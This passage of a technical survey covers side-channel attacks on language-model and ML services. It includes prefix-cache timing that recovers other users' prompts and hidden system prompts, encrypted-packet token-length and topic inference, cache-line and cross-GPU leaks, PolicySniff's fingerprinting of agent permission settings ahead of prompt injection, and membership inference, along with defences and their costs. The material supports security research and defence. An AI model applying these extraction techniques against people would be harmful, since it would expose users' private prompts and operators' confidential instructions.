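An attacker who wants another user's photograph has to reconstruct it from a trace of the program that opened it. Text can be easier to recover because it consists of separate tokens. The attacker can guess the next token and look for a sign that the guess was right. Language-model services give off several useful signals, and the attacker has to be in a different place to read each one:

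| Signal | Attacker's position | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first token, or the order of replies | Ordinary customer of the same service | Whether someone recently sent a given text, and sometimes the text itself |
| Sizes and timing of encrypted packets | Anywhere on the network path | The topic, or an approximation of the reply |
| Cache traces of token lookups | Ordinary program on the same computer | Tokens in the prompt and reply |
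| Delays in the attacker's own graphics work | Ordinary program on the same server | The length of a reply, a refusal or an agent's settings |

### Why a repeated beginning is faster

Before a language model replies, it computes numbers called keys and values for every token of the prompt and uses them to process later tokens. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a prefix cache can reuse them for any prompt with the same beginning. The model must process the whole prompt before it produces the first token of its reply, so that token arrives sooner when the beginning of the prompt is cached.

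*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much time one cached token saves. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations per token, which take 0.045 milliseconds on an NVIDIA A100, a common data-centre graphics processor. Loading the token's cached values instead takes about 0.35 microseconds. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) reports timings for a model of similar size on an A100, using prompts that shared their first 2,119 tokens. The first output token arrived after 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 milliseconds with it, a saving of 0.055 milliseconds per cached token.

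A remote client can often detect a difference of 117 milliseconds from one request. Detecting a single cached token is much harder because it saves only about 50 microseconds. That is only twice the smallest difference that Vanderlinden and colleagues detected in round trips over the internet, and the load on a language-model server changes constantly.

### Guessing one token at a time

An attacker who could test only whole prompts might have to try all Vⁿ prompts of n tokens, where V is the vocabulary size. But a prefix cache also lets the attacker test partial guesses. The attacker can try up to V first tokens, keep the one the server has cached, and then try up to V second tokens after it. Continuing this way takes at most V × n guesses. For ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the maximum falls from about 10⁴⁷ to 500,000. The attacker can reduce the number of guesses much further by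 using another language model to suggest likely next tokens.

Many servers divide the cache into blocks and match only whole blocks, so the attacker has to guess several tokens at once. Suppose a bank's assistant puts an eight-digit account number after some fixed wording, each digit is one token, and the blocks line up with the digits:

| Digits per block | Blocks to guess | Most guesses per block | Most guesses in total |
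|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| 4 | 2 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 8 | 1 | 100 million | 100 million |

vLLM, a widely used serving program, uses blocks of 16 tokens by default, and Addagada notes that version 0.26.0 no longer allows blocks of one. With a vocabulary of 152,000, a single 16-token block of free text has about 10⁸³ possible contents. However, large blocks give little protection when the attacker knows everything except one field. An attacker who already suspects a particular account number can put it into the fixed wording and test it with one request, whatever the block size.

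The attacker's own requests are another obstacle. When the attacker tests a guess, the server caches it, so a second test is fast even if nobody else has sent that text. The attacker can average several timings only by clearing the cache between them, which also removes the text they want to recover.

### PromptPeek and the order of replies

PromptPeek, an attack that Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *I Know What You Asked*, reads the order of replies instead of their timing. SGLang, another serving program, can first serve the waiting requests that have the most text in the cache. The attack uses this rule to test candidates for the next token:

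1. The attacker fills the queue with identical dummy requests, which contain the text recovered so far followed by an unlikely token.
2. The attacker sends the candidates, then another group of dummies.
3. A candidate that matches the victim's prompt is fully cached, as the dummies now are, so it keeps its place between the two groups. A wrong candidate has one fewer token in the cache and comes back last.

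Wu and colleagues tested PromptPeek on Llama 2 13B, running on one A100. They report 95% success at recovering whole prompts without prior knowledge, but this includes prompts that they recovered only in part:

| Type of prompt | Fully recovered | Partly recovered | Candidate requests per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates from a prompt marketplace | 31% | 57% | 212 |
| Role-playing instructions | 78% | 22% | 126 |
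| Single instructions | 90% | 10% | 172 |

The request counts do not include the dummies. In these tests the attacker sent one candidate at a time, and the method needs more than 16 dummies on each side of it, so each guess took at least 35 requests. At 126 candidates per token, that is about 4,400 requests per token. Sending candidates in larger batches would require fewer dummies per candidate.

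The attack needs far fewer requests when the attacker has background knowledge. When the attacker knew the template of a fitness prompt, finding the user's sex, age, weight and height took 60 candidate requests. Recovering the token "Frank", from a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 requests without background knowledge and 24 with it.

The victim's prompt also has to stay in memory until the attacker has finished. The average length of recovered text held steady up to 200 simulated users and then fell sharply. Each user sent only 40 requests every three hours, so 200 users sent less than one request per second in total. A busy commercial server would probably push prompts out of graphics memory much sooner, but some services keep them in other storage for longer. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists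 cache lifetimes from five minutes at Anthropic to hours or days at DeepSeek.

Wu and colleagues reported the attack to SGLang's developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance, which employs three of the team. When the paper was published, only ByteDance had acknowledged the leak, and the team was discussing changes with SGLang.

### Timing a hidden system prompt

Song and colleagues measured the delay before the first token, so their attack works without SGLang's ordering rule. They targeted a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer puts before every user's message. The attacker can clear the cache and repeat a measurement as often as they like, because sending the chatbot any message makes the server load these instructions again. This wouldn't work on another user's one-off message, which would disappear the first time the attacker cleared the cache.

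The team ran a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on SGLang and timed it over a local network. Increasing the number of timings from one to ten raised the detection rate for cached tokens from 88% to 99% and lowered the false-positive rate from 10% to 0.3%. In the full attack, the team recovered tokens with 89% accuracy, using about 111 queries per token.

The figure of 111 queries per token also appears to leave out the requests that clear the cache. The attack made 5.57 guesses per token and timed each one ten times, each time along with a prompt certain to miss the cache, which accounts for all 111 queries. Clearing the cache took another 15 requests and about five seconds. If the attacker clears it before each of the ten timings of every guess, one token takes nearly five minutes.

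Most of the recovered texts were short. In the more successful half of 200 test prompts, the attack recovered 11.6 tokens on average and 81 at most. Song and colleagues attribute the short lengths to the model that suggested the next token, which they had trained for only a few hours, so the attack would probably recover more with a better model.

### What commercial services share

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial services in September and October 2024. One account sent a random prompt of 5,000 tokens, and another account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The team compared response times for 250 of these second prompts with those for 250 new prompts. They used random prompts so that neither group would be easier to process because of its text.

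Researchers found caching at eight providers. At seven, including OpenAI, Microsoft Azure and Perplexity, unrelated customers shared a cache. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache affected a model that turns text into numerical vectors, not the chat models tested. After the team reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations.

Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect one extra cached token, so they could not recover prompts token by token. Their results show that customers could check whether someone had sent a long, known text, but not that they could recover an unknown one.

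Even that can be damaging, for instance if a competitor learns that a law firm is analysing papers about a particular merger. Song and colleagues built a document-summary application on DeepSeek and tested whether one user could tell which of 200 known documents another had uploaded. The attack was 89% accurate, with a false-positive rate of 5%. DeepSeek keeps each customer's cache separate, but the application sent all its users' documents through its developer's account, so they shared a cache. Gu and colleagues had found no timing difference at DeepSeek, possibly because their prompts were much shorter than Song and colleagues' documents, which had 12,000 to 24,000 tokens.

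Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, found that this problem is common among relays, which pass customers' requests to model providers. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and Anthropic's own service separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation. But relays often send many customers' requests through one provider account. All five relay programs the team ran let one customer detect another's prompts when the two shared an account, and none gave each customer a separate account by default.

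Sun and colleagues detected shared caches for 12 of 28 popular models on OpenRouter, a large commercial relay. They found no sharing for one model, got inconclusive results for 11 and did not test the other four. On one route, they detected sharing in all five tests when OpenRouter used its own provider account, but in none of five when each customer supplied a separate provider key.

These tests used the cached-token counts that providers report for each request, so they didn't need timing and avoided network noise. On one production route, the team recovered eight consecutive words, each from a list of four. Guessing one word at a time takes at most 32 guesses, even though there are 65,536 possible sequences. Recovering unknown text is still difficult, because a real message offers far more choices at each step, and rounded counts, changes of server or request limits can stop the search.

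Providers usually cache only prompts above a minimum length, often 1,024 tokens. This minimum does not protect short requests to coding agents, because the agents put long public instructions before the user's request. Sun and colleagues examined 17 public sets of instructions from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and all exceeded 1,024 tokens.

A cache hit means that someone who shares the cache sent the text within the last few minutes, hours or days. It isn't evidence that the text was in the model's training set, because a document written after training ended can cause a hit, and a training document causes a miss unless someone has sent it recently. The hit doesn't identify the sender unless the text does.

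### Caches that match by meaning

Some applications use a semantic cache, which stores replies and reuses one when a new question is similar enough to an old one. The cache turns each question into a vector and compares it with the stored vectors. A hit takes milliseconds and a miss can take seconds, so an attacker can easily tell them apart. The attacker doesn't need to match another user's exact wording, and a hit returns the reply that the model wrote for that user.

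Song and colleagues tested this on GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache. The attacker wanted to know whether someone had asked for a meeting agenda about a named patient with a particular illness:

| The other user's request | Flagged with one probe | Flagged with five probes |
|---|---|---|
| Same name, same illness | 81.4% | 95.4% |
| Same name, different illness | 11.6% | 15.2% |
| Different name, same illness | 5.4% | 6.2% |
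| Unrelated request | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The team reports an average false-positive rate of 5.6% for five probes, but this average counts the unrelated requests twice. For an attacker who knows that the request is about Alice's health, the rate is 15.2%. If 5% of the patients in such requests had heart disease, only about a quarter of the requests flagged for it would be about heart disease.

The team's defence replaces names, email addresses and similar details with placeholders before the comparison. This step added about 6 milliseconds to a cache hit that normally takes 140. An attacker might still learn that someone had asked about heart disease, but not who the question was about.

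### What it costs to separate users

Giving each user a separate prefix cache stops other users from detecting that user's prompts. vLLM supports this with a secret value, called a salt, that it mixes into the label of each cached block. Two users with different salts get different labels for the same text, so neither can cause a hit on the other's blocks. A semantic cache matches by similarity, so a salt can't separate its users. The operator has to divide the stored replies by user instead.

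How much separate caches slow the service depends on the model and on how often users send the same text. Chu and colleagues found that they increased the delay before the first token by 2.3–8.9% on a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8.3–38.9% on one with 70 billion. As a faster alternative, they propose SafeKV, which keeps new text private at first and shares it only after it passes a series of filters for sensitive content. SafeKV reduced the extra delay by up to 41% compared with full separation and raised throughput by up to 2.66 times.

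Selective sharing works only as well as its filters, which look mainly for personal details such as names, account numbers and locations. A confidential business plan may contain none of these, although an operator can add code words for the filters to catch. SafeKV also monitors reuse and makes text private again if unusual patterns suggest probing. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) proposes another form of selective isolation. *Mirage* (2026) notes a drawback of this approach: the beginning of a prompt, once marked as sensitive, must be fully recomputed for everyone who uses it.

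When public instructions always come first, the operator can share the cache for those instructions and start a private cache where the user's text begins. Sun and colleagues estimate that this would raise costs by only 1.7–2.5% in the traffic they replayed. Addagada proposes the same idea and estimates that it would keep 93% of the time saved by full sharing in a typical case. Neither figure comes from a live service, but this design is the more convincing compromise for agents because it doesn't rely on a filter to detect secrets.

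Increasing the number of tokens that must match is a weaker defence. In a simulation by Song and colleagues, requiring four matching tokens instead of one reduced the share of tokens recovered from 92% to 49%. Providers could also delay cached replies so that their timing looks like that of uncached ones. Chu and colleagues object that this would remove most of the benefit of caching to users, because the delay has to match even unusually slow replies. Gu and colleagues point out that the provider would still save computing time.

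### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper on the network doesn't need an account with the service. Many services stream a reply as the model writes it, sometimes with one token in each packet. The eavesdropper can then work out each token's length by taking the packet's size and subtracting the constant amount that encryption adds.

For example, the reply "You should see a doctor" might produce token lengths of 3, 7, 4, 2 and 7, counting spaces. "You should buy a ticket" would produce the same lengths. The eavesdropper must therefore choose among the replies that fit, using the context and knowledge of how assistants usually write.

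In 2024, Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to turn a sequence of token lengths into plausible sentences. Gu and colleagues describe the result as partial extraction of the replies. Cloudflare responded by adding text of random length to each streamed token, which hides the token's true length. OpenAI and Microsoft adopted similar padding after McDonald and Bar Or reported another attack in 2025.

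That attack, Whisper Leak, detects a topic but doesn't recover any words. Detecting a topic is easier because a classifier can use the whole pattern of packets, even when several tokens share a packet. Packet sizes were much more useful than timing. On a scale where 100% means finding every target conversation with no false alarms, one type of classifier averaged 97% with sizes alone and 72% with timing alone.

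The projection that an eavesdropper could find 5–20% of target conversations without a false alarm rests on a small test. For several models, the projected precision falls from 100% to exactly 10.5% when the eavesdropper tries to find half of the targets. One false alarm among about 2,340 background conversations would produce that figure, so the test set probably had about that many. Even with no false alarms in 2,340 conversations, the true rate could still be 13 per 10,000. If the eavesdropper found 20% of the targets at that rate, fewer than 2% of the flagged conversations would be about the topic.

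The target was also narrow, since the 100 target prompts were rewordings of one question about money laundering, while the background questions ranged from rainbows to job interviews. A classifier might do much worse at separating the target from other questions about financial crime. But a larger training set improved the attack, and an eavesdropper could combine evidence from several conversations with the same user.

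McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences on GPT-4o mini, using the same 100% scale:

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding of random length | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger packets |
| Five tokens per packet | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in chunks |
| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The defences worked unusually poorly on this model. In simulations on several other models, sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably makes current attacks impractical, although it doesn't change the timing of packets.

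### Timing the easy words

Packet timing reveals more when a service uses speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass. The server keeps the draft up to the first token that the large model rejects. Predictable text therefore arrives in bursts, while unusual text arrives more slowly. If a reply contains a well-known proverb followed by a rare surname, the proverb might take two passes and the surname four.

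In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024), Carlini and Nasr used these differences to tell prompts apart. According to McDonald and Bar Or, Carlini and Nasr could also recover sensitive information in some active attacks. Gu and colleagues cite this work and a 2024 attack by Wei and colleagues as ways to extract replies from the delays between packets.

Padding each packet doesn't hide the delays between packets. Sending packets of equal size at a fixed rate would hide them, but it uses more bandwidth and slows the reply. McDonald and Bar Or therefore prefer adding fake packets, but in their tests this lowered the scores of timing-only attacks by at most about eight percentage points.

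McDonald and Bar Or describe an attack by Zhang and colleagues that uses the total response time to estimate the number of tokens in a reply. In a translation service, the token count can reveal the target language, because the same sentence needs more tokens in some languages than in others.

### Token lookups on a shared computer

A model that runs on the user's own computer sends no packets, but another program on that computer may be able to see traces of its memory accesses. *I Know What You Said*, presented at USENIX Security in 2025, exploits the model's lookups in a table where each row corresponds to a token, so an attacker who knows which row the model read can identify the token.

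If the attacker's program opens the same model file, the operating system normally keeps one copy in memory for both programs, which makes Flush+Reload possible. A rough calculation suggests that the attacker can keep up with the model. Checking one cache line for each of 32,000 tokens, at about 280 cycles per check, takes roughly 3 milliseconds on a 3 GHz processor, and a model that generates 20 tokens a second leaves 50 milliseconds between lookups.

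The attacker can therefore see the reply's tokens in order. The prompt is harder to recover because the model looks up many of its tokens almost at once, so a single sweep of the table would show which tokens it contains but not their order. Giving each program a private copy of the table would stop Flush+Reload, but each copy would take about 260 megabytes, with 4,096 two-byte numbers per token. An attacker could also still try the less precise Prime+Probe.

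### Watching a model from a neighbouring program

An attacker who shares a server with a language model can sometimes learn about the model's work by timing their own programs. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who rents one graphics processor while the victim uses another. Both processors use the same main memory, so the attacker's reads slow down while the victim's model is generating a reply.

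The length of each slow period closely tracked the length of the reply. For models that refuse briefly and answer at length, it also revealed refusals with up to 95.5% accuracy, averaged over refusals and answers. The attack failed on about a third of newly started victim programs. It requires the model to write to main memory continuously, and a standard vLLM set-up that wrote in short bursts didn't leak measurably. Putting the two customers on separate memory controllers almost removed the signal.

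*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes a similar leak in NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a main processor and a graphics processor. Operators can divide the graphics processor into isolated partitions, but the partitions share the software that moves data between the two processors' memories. A program in one partition estimated how many tokens a model in another had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security problem, because the leaked information is coarse.

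In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) inferred how an operator had configured an AI agent. Some agents ask for permission before a consequential action, such as deleting files, while others act without asking. An attacker planning to plant malicious instructions in a web page or email would prefer an agent that doesn't ask.

The operator puts this setting in the system prompt, and the server caches it before the attack begins. The setting still influences how the model processes the task that follows. In a mixture-of-experts model, it can change which experts process each token. If the software runs each selected expert separately, this also changes when work runs on the graphics processor. The attacker's program runs on the same processor and times its own small jobs, without seeing the agent's prompts or replies.

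The attack identified the setting with 94% accuracy on the main test, where guessing gives 50%. It was still 89% accurate on tasks where both settings led the agent to the same decision, so the timing revealed information about the setting that the decision did not.

However, the attacker must know the model, the exact task and the two possible settings, and must have already timed that task under both. The test also assumed that the agent handled one request at a time and that nobody else was using the processor. The attacker's constant timing measurements raised the agent's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator would probably notice. The main test doesn't show that the attack would work on the many servers that combine the experts' work into a fixed sequence of operations.

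Fu and colleagues also tested a version in which a separate, trusted program decided whether an action needed approval. The model no longer received the setting, and the timing classifier stopped working. This is a good solution for simple actions such as deleting a file, but the trusted program needs reliable information about what the user has authorised, which it would have to infer from a request such as "deal with my email".

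## How the attacks compare with query-only attacks

Giving an attacker a side channel in addition to the model's answers can't make the best possible attack worse, because the attacker can ignore the side channel. But a particular attack that uses the side channel can do worse than a query-only attack, for instance if a classifier trained on few examples fits the noise in the timings, or if repeated timing uses up a limited number of queries.

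An attacker may learn more or less from a side channel alone than from labels alone. Suppose a network labels two photographs "ship", one with probability 0.55 and the other with 0.99. If running time depends on confidence, the two photographs take different times to process. But the attacker may not be able to tell from the time that a label is wrong, and in an overfitted model a wrong label is strong evidence that the image wasn't in the training set.

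A signal that depends on the input only through the scores gives no new information to an attacker who already has them. A signal from deeper inside the network could add something, but probably not much. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues write in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) that even attacks with access to a model's internals have done only marginally better than attacks that use its outputs.

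### Membership attacks with scores

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) by Carlini and colleagues is still the strongest score-based attack for someone who can train more than about 128 shadow models. It converts the probability p of the correct label to log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 1, so 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. A version that needs less computation uses only shadow models trained without the example and tests whether the target's confidence is unusually high compared with theirs.

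RMIA, a newer attack, also compares the example with others from the same population, and can work with one or two shadow models. It does better than LiRA when the attacker can train only a few shadow models. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) tested both attacks with 64 shadow models. In the setting that leaked most, LiRA found a median of 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, and RMIA found 6%. LiRA did no better than guessing in the setting that leaked least.

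*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) describes LiRA, which uses 32 to 256 shadow models, as too computationally demanding for most realistic scenarios. Jebreel and colleagues allowed their attacker 256 shadow models but made other conditions more realistic. They trained the target models with standard methods against overfitting and required the attacker to choose the threshold using shadow models alone. Under these conditions, LiRA was much weaker, and its false-positive rate deviated from the intended rate.

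A small rise in the false-positive rate matters when members are rare. Suppose an attack finds 10% of members and is expected to wrongly flag 0.1% of non-members. Among 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are members, it would flag 100 members and 99 non-members. If the true false-positive rate were 0.5%, it would flag 495 non-members, and the share of correct flags would fall from 50% to 17%.

### Membership attacks with labels only

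Attackers who can't see a model's scores usually estimate how far an example is from the decision boundary, because members tend to be further away. Earlier attacks searched in many directions for the smallest change that flips the label, which typically took more than 1,000 queries per example. *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DHAttack, which avoids this search. It moves every image in equal steps towards the same all-white image, counts the steps until the label changes, and compares this count with counts from shadow models trained without the image.

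DHAttack needs only 5 to 30 queries per image, but by default it first uses 20,000 queries to label the data for its shadow models. Including the setup queries, testing at 30 queries per image averages 1,030 queries per image for 20 images and 50 for 1,000 images. On one network trained on CIFAR-10, DHAttack found more than ten times as many members as earlier label-only attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

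Other attacks reduce the number of queries further. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) uses one query per example, compared with about 6,000 for the label-only attacks it was meant to replace. *LoMime* (2026) copies the target and then tests membership on the copy, which requires no further queries to the target. A side channel that saves queries is therefore less useful than it was when label-only attacks needed thousands.

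### Large language models

Language models are harder targets, partly because developers often train them on each text only once. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to test whether LiRA would work at this scale, using 128 shadow models per attack. When the target saw each text once, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the AUC for a model with a billion was only 0.553. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the text raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

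Attacks that need less compute do worse. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six published attacks on partly trained models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The members were text the model had already seen, and the non-members were text scheduled for later in training. The training order was random, so the two groups came from the same distribution. None of the attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5.

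The latest results are somewhat higher. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the best average AUC was 0.68, which two attacks reached. One of them adjusts the text's loss for how well the text compresses. Its AUC was 0.59 on text from the main training stage and 0.78 on text from a later stage that included curated maths problems.

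These figures may be slightly too high. Shi and colleagues removed non-members that shared many 13-word-piece sequences with the training data, but apparently didn't remove members that shared as many with the rest of that data. Members could then contain more phrases that also appear elsewhere in the training data, which would lower their loss. A classifier that uses only the words can't rule this out, because it has no information about which phrases are common in the training data. *CheckMIABench* criticises an earlier benchmark for a similar one-sided filter.

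Much higher scores usually come from tests that split the text by date. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of up to 0.958 on WikiMIA, where members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and non-members date from 2023 or later. A classifier that never used the model found 94.7% of the members on this benchmark at a 5% false-positive rate.

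Most of these attacks use the model's loss or token probabilities, and attackers without access to them do worse. In *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025), existing label-only attacks scored close to 0.5 in most tests. A side channel that revealed the loss could help such attackers, but even the exact loss would give them only the modest results above.

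### A comparison on the same models

The best direct comparison comes from Sanjaya and Mishra, who attacked the same small image networks with scores, with labels and with power measurements. They measured power with physical probes, so their results show what an execution signal can reveal but not what software can read.

Their strongest results were for CINIC-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives the AUC, followed by the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%:

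| Attacker's information | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.94, 39% | 0.86, 9% |
| Labels only | 0.90, 17% | 0.80, 13% |
| Power, 32-bit board | 0.91, 20% | 0.74, 4% |
| Power, 8-bit board | 0.89, 22% | 0.78, 5% |

The attack based on power had a higher AUC than the attack based on labels in 11 of 16 combinations of network, dataset and board, but it found more members at a false-positive rate of 1% in only three. In one of those three, the difference was a single member (48 out of 2,000 instead of 47).

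The label-only attack, which is based on DHAttack, may do better at low false-positive rates because it evaluates each image separately against 256 shadow models that didn't train on it. The power attack trains one classifier per class on traces from four shadow models, so it can't correct for an image that is unusually easy. Applying the same correction to the power attack would make the comparison fairer, but would require recording power traces for each image on many shadow models.

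The score-based attack is also weaker than it could be, since it uses an older method with four shadow models. An attacker with scores can derive the label from them and run the label-only attack, so having scores should never be worse than having only labels. Yet at a false-positive rate of 1%, the score-based attack found fewer members than the label-only attack on six of the eight networks. Using LiRA would probably have widened the gap between the score-based attack and the power-based one.

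Much of the power signal came from whether the network classified the image correctly. On the fully connected CINIC-10 network, which overfitted badly, calling an image a member whenever the network labelled it correctly would have been 87% accurate, compared with 83% for the power attack on the 32-bit board. When Sanjaya and Mishra used only correctly classified images, the AUC of the power attack fell from 0.91 to 0.69, so some signal remained. An attacker who saw the network's labels could still have got most of the result with a single query.

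Choosing a threshold was also difficult. On a fully connected network for handwritten digits, the AUC was 0.62 on both boards, but the attack's default threshold gave a false-positive rate of 10% on one and 49% on the other.

### Searching for adversarial examples

Guo and colleagues needed a median of 944 queries on ImageNet photographs when they had access to the model's scores. Label-only search has no comparable single figure. It can start from an image the model already gets wrong and keep moving it closer to the original, so the number of queries depends on how small a change the attacker wants.

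Earlier label-only membership attacks use the same kind of search to measure distance, and the recent DHAttack experiments show how many queries it can take. For one CIFAR-10 image, the smallest change found had a normalised size of 0.597 after 500 queries, 0.115 after 1,000 and 0.103 after 2,000. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that a reliable measurement takes at least 1,000 queries, but this is a rough guide because they show only four images in detail.

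Nakai and colleagues report that their timing attack on a microcontroller used 4,704 queries, compared with 23,000 to 300,000 for label-only attacks, which don't use scores. They took the larger numbers from a 2019 paper instead of running those attacks on their own network. A fair comparison would use the same network, the same images and the same limit on the size of the change to the image. A label-only attack that uses 300,000 queries may have found a much smaller change than the timing attack did.

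The figure of 4,704 queries is also specific to one digit. A digit that needed five increases in the perturbation instead of three would take 7,840. Guo and colleagues' photographs had about 150,000 colour values each, nearly 200 times the number of pixels in a digit image, but their median search took a fifth of the 4,704 queries.

A timing query also isn't equivalent to an ordinary one, because connection noise affects the measured time but not the returned label. With one microsecond of noise, repeating every timing often enough to detect one extra active node reliably would take more than 180 million queries in total. The search can tolerate some wrong decisions, so it wouldn't need that many, but 4,704 queries is realistic only with very precise measurements.

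The random-noise baseline used far fewer queries. Nakai and colleagues raised the noise in steps of 0.05 until the network made a mistake, which happened at 0.35 on average. That took about seven queries if they tried one noise pattern per step. An attacker with 4,704 queries could try hundreds of patterns at each level and keep the best.

A better experiment would run the same pixel-by-pixel search three times, guided first by the correct label's probability, then by the running time, and finally by the predicted label alone. Comparing the first two runs would show how much the search loses by using time instead of the probability, and comparing the last two would show how much timing adds.

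### The software attacks side by side

The software attacks differ in almost everything that affects their results:

| Attack | Attacker's information | Requests | Model attacked | Result | Query-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-exit timing, by Li, Liu and colleagues | Reply times, plus scores or labels | 10 timings per image, plus ordinary queries | Networks with 2–6 exits | Accuracy up from 68% to 77% in one case | Same attack without exit depth |
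| GATEBLEED, by Kalyanapu and colleagues | Timing of the matrix unit, from the same core | One timed instruction per run | Transformer, roughly 9 million weights | 81% accuracy | None on this model |
| Password timing, by Ali and colleagues | Reply times | One per password | spaCy text labeller | AUC of at least 0.992 | Confidence-based attack, tested separately |
| Detector evasion, by Biton and colleagues | Reply times and labels | At least 21 per round | YOLOv3 | Smaller perturbations | Their own search without timing |
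| Detector dataset inference, by Biton and colleagues | Reply times | One per image | YOLOv3, trained on 2,000 images | Calculated error bound | None |
| Microcontroller timing, by Nakai and colleagues | Device timing and labels | 4,704 in one example | Roughly 110,000 weights | Perturbation about half as large | Random noise |

The attacks can't be ranked by their results, because an AUC for new passwords and an accuracy for an early-exit transformer measure performance on different tasks. Comparing each attack with its baseline is more informative. The early-exit study ran each attack with and without its signal to measure how much the signal added. Among the adversarial-example attacks, Dan and colleagues' attack on random forests was compared with the most demanding baseline, a state-of-the-art label-only attack. The detector attack outperformed a weak label-only search.

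GATEBLEED could easily have included the missing baseline. The transformer computes a confidence value to decide whether to stop, and the paper could have thresholded that value and measured the accuracy on the same inputs. If the confidence value gave 90% accuracy and the matrix-unit side channel gave 81%, the side channel would be a good substitute for hidden scores. If both gave 81%, almost all of the useful information would be in the exit decision. Neither result would justify the paper's suggestion that its attack can outperform attacks that use full outputs, because that comparison is with earlier attacks on other models.

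### What queries reveal about another user's input

If a service keeps its users separate and its model's weights θ don't change, the answer to an attacker's query q is f(q, θ), perhaps with some randomness. This answer doesn't depend on another user's input, so the attacker learns nothing about that input, however many queries they send.

Queries can reveal something about other users' inputs if users share part of the system. The answer is then f(q, θ, s), where the shared state s depends on what other people have sent. For example, a filter that rejects near-copies of earlier queries reveals that someone has sent a similar image, and a semantic cache may return a reply written for another user. If a provider reports cached tokens, an attacker can learn that someone else's prompt began the same way without measuring response times. If the provider later trains on users' messages, an attacker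 can also try membership inference or try to get the model to repeat them.

The attacker may also see the other user's answer. If a skin-cancer service replies "malignant", the reply reveals more than its timing does. An attacker can query the service with other pictures to learn which kinds of mole get that answer. In this case, a side-channel experiment should include a baseline that uses the answer and everything else the attacker knows, except the timing. FEATUREBLEED lacked such a baseline, although it combined the answer, the attacker's other knowledge and the timing to infer hidden medical records.

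If users share nothing and the attacker can't see the answer, a side channel is the only technical route to the input. This applies to a photograph processed in a secure enclave or a message sent over an encrypted connection. There is no query-only attack to compare with, so the baseline is the attacker's best guess without the side channel. That guess can be quite good. In one PromptPeek experiment, background knowledge removed nearly all of the guessing, so the attacker had far less left to learn from the cache.

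### Where a side channel adds most

A side channel can add a great deal when the attacker can't otherwise see the model's prediction. Sanjaya and Mishra's result therefore matters for embedded devices that act on a prediction without displaying it. When the attacker sees labels, the gain is smaller and depends on whether execution varies with the model's confidence, as it does in early-exit networks and some object detectors. Better label-only methods have also made labels more useful to attackers.

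When a service returns full scores, a side channel usually adds little to membership inference or adversarial search. Early-exit networks are a partial exception, because exit depth helps the attacker interpret the scores.

A side channel also adds little when the model has barely memorised its training data. Sanjaya and Mishra trained the same digit network on different numbers of images:

| Training images | AUC with scores | AUC with power, 32-bit board |
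|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 5,000 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both attacks got weaker as the network generalised better. Attacks on large language models trained once on each text are probably limited in a similar way, since even LiRA does only moderately well on them. However, this limit applies only to information that passes through the model. An output filter that stores the training text can reveal membership even if the model has memorised none of it, as Debenedetti and colleagues showed by recovering keys that their models had never seen.

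## What defences stop, and what they cost

A side-channel attack depends on four conditions. The model or the software around it must hold information the attacker wants, and its execution must vary with that information. The attacker must share a machine, network or service with it and be able to measure the variation. A defence works if it removes any one of these conditions.

Hiding the model's scores does not remove these side channels. An early-exit network, for instance, stops at the same layer whether the service returns a probability, a label or nothing. Restricting the output makes query-only attacks harder, but attackers can still learn just as much from timing the replies.

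### Limiting what the model memorises

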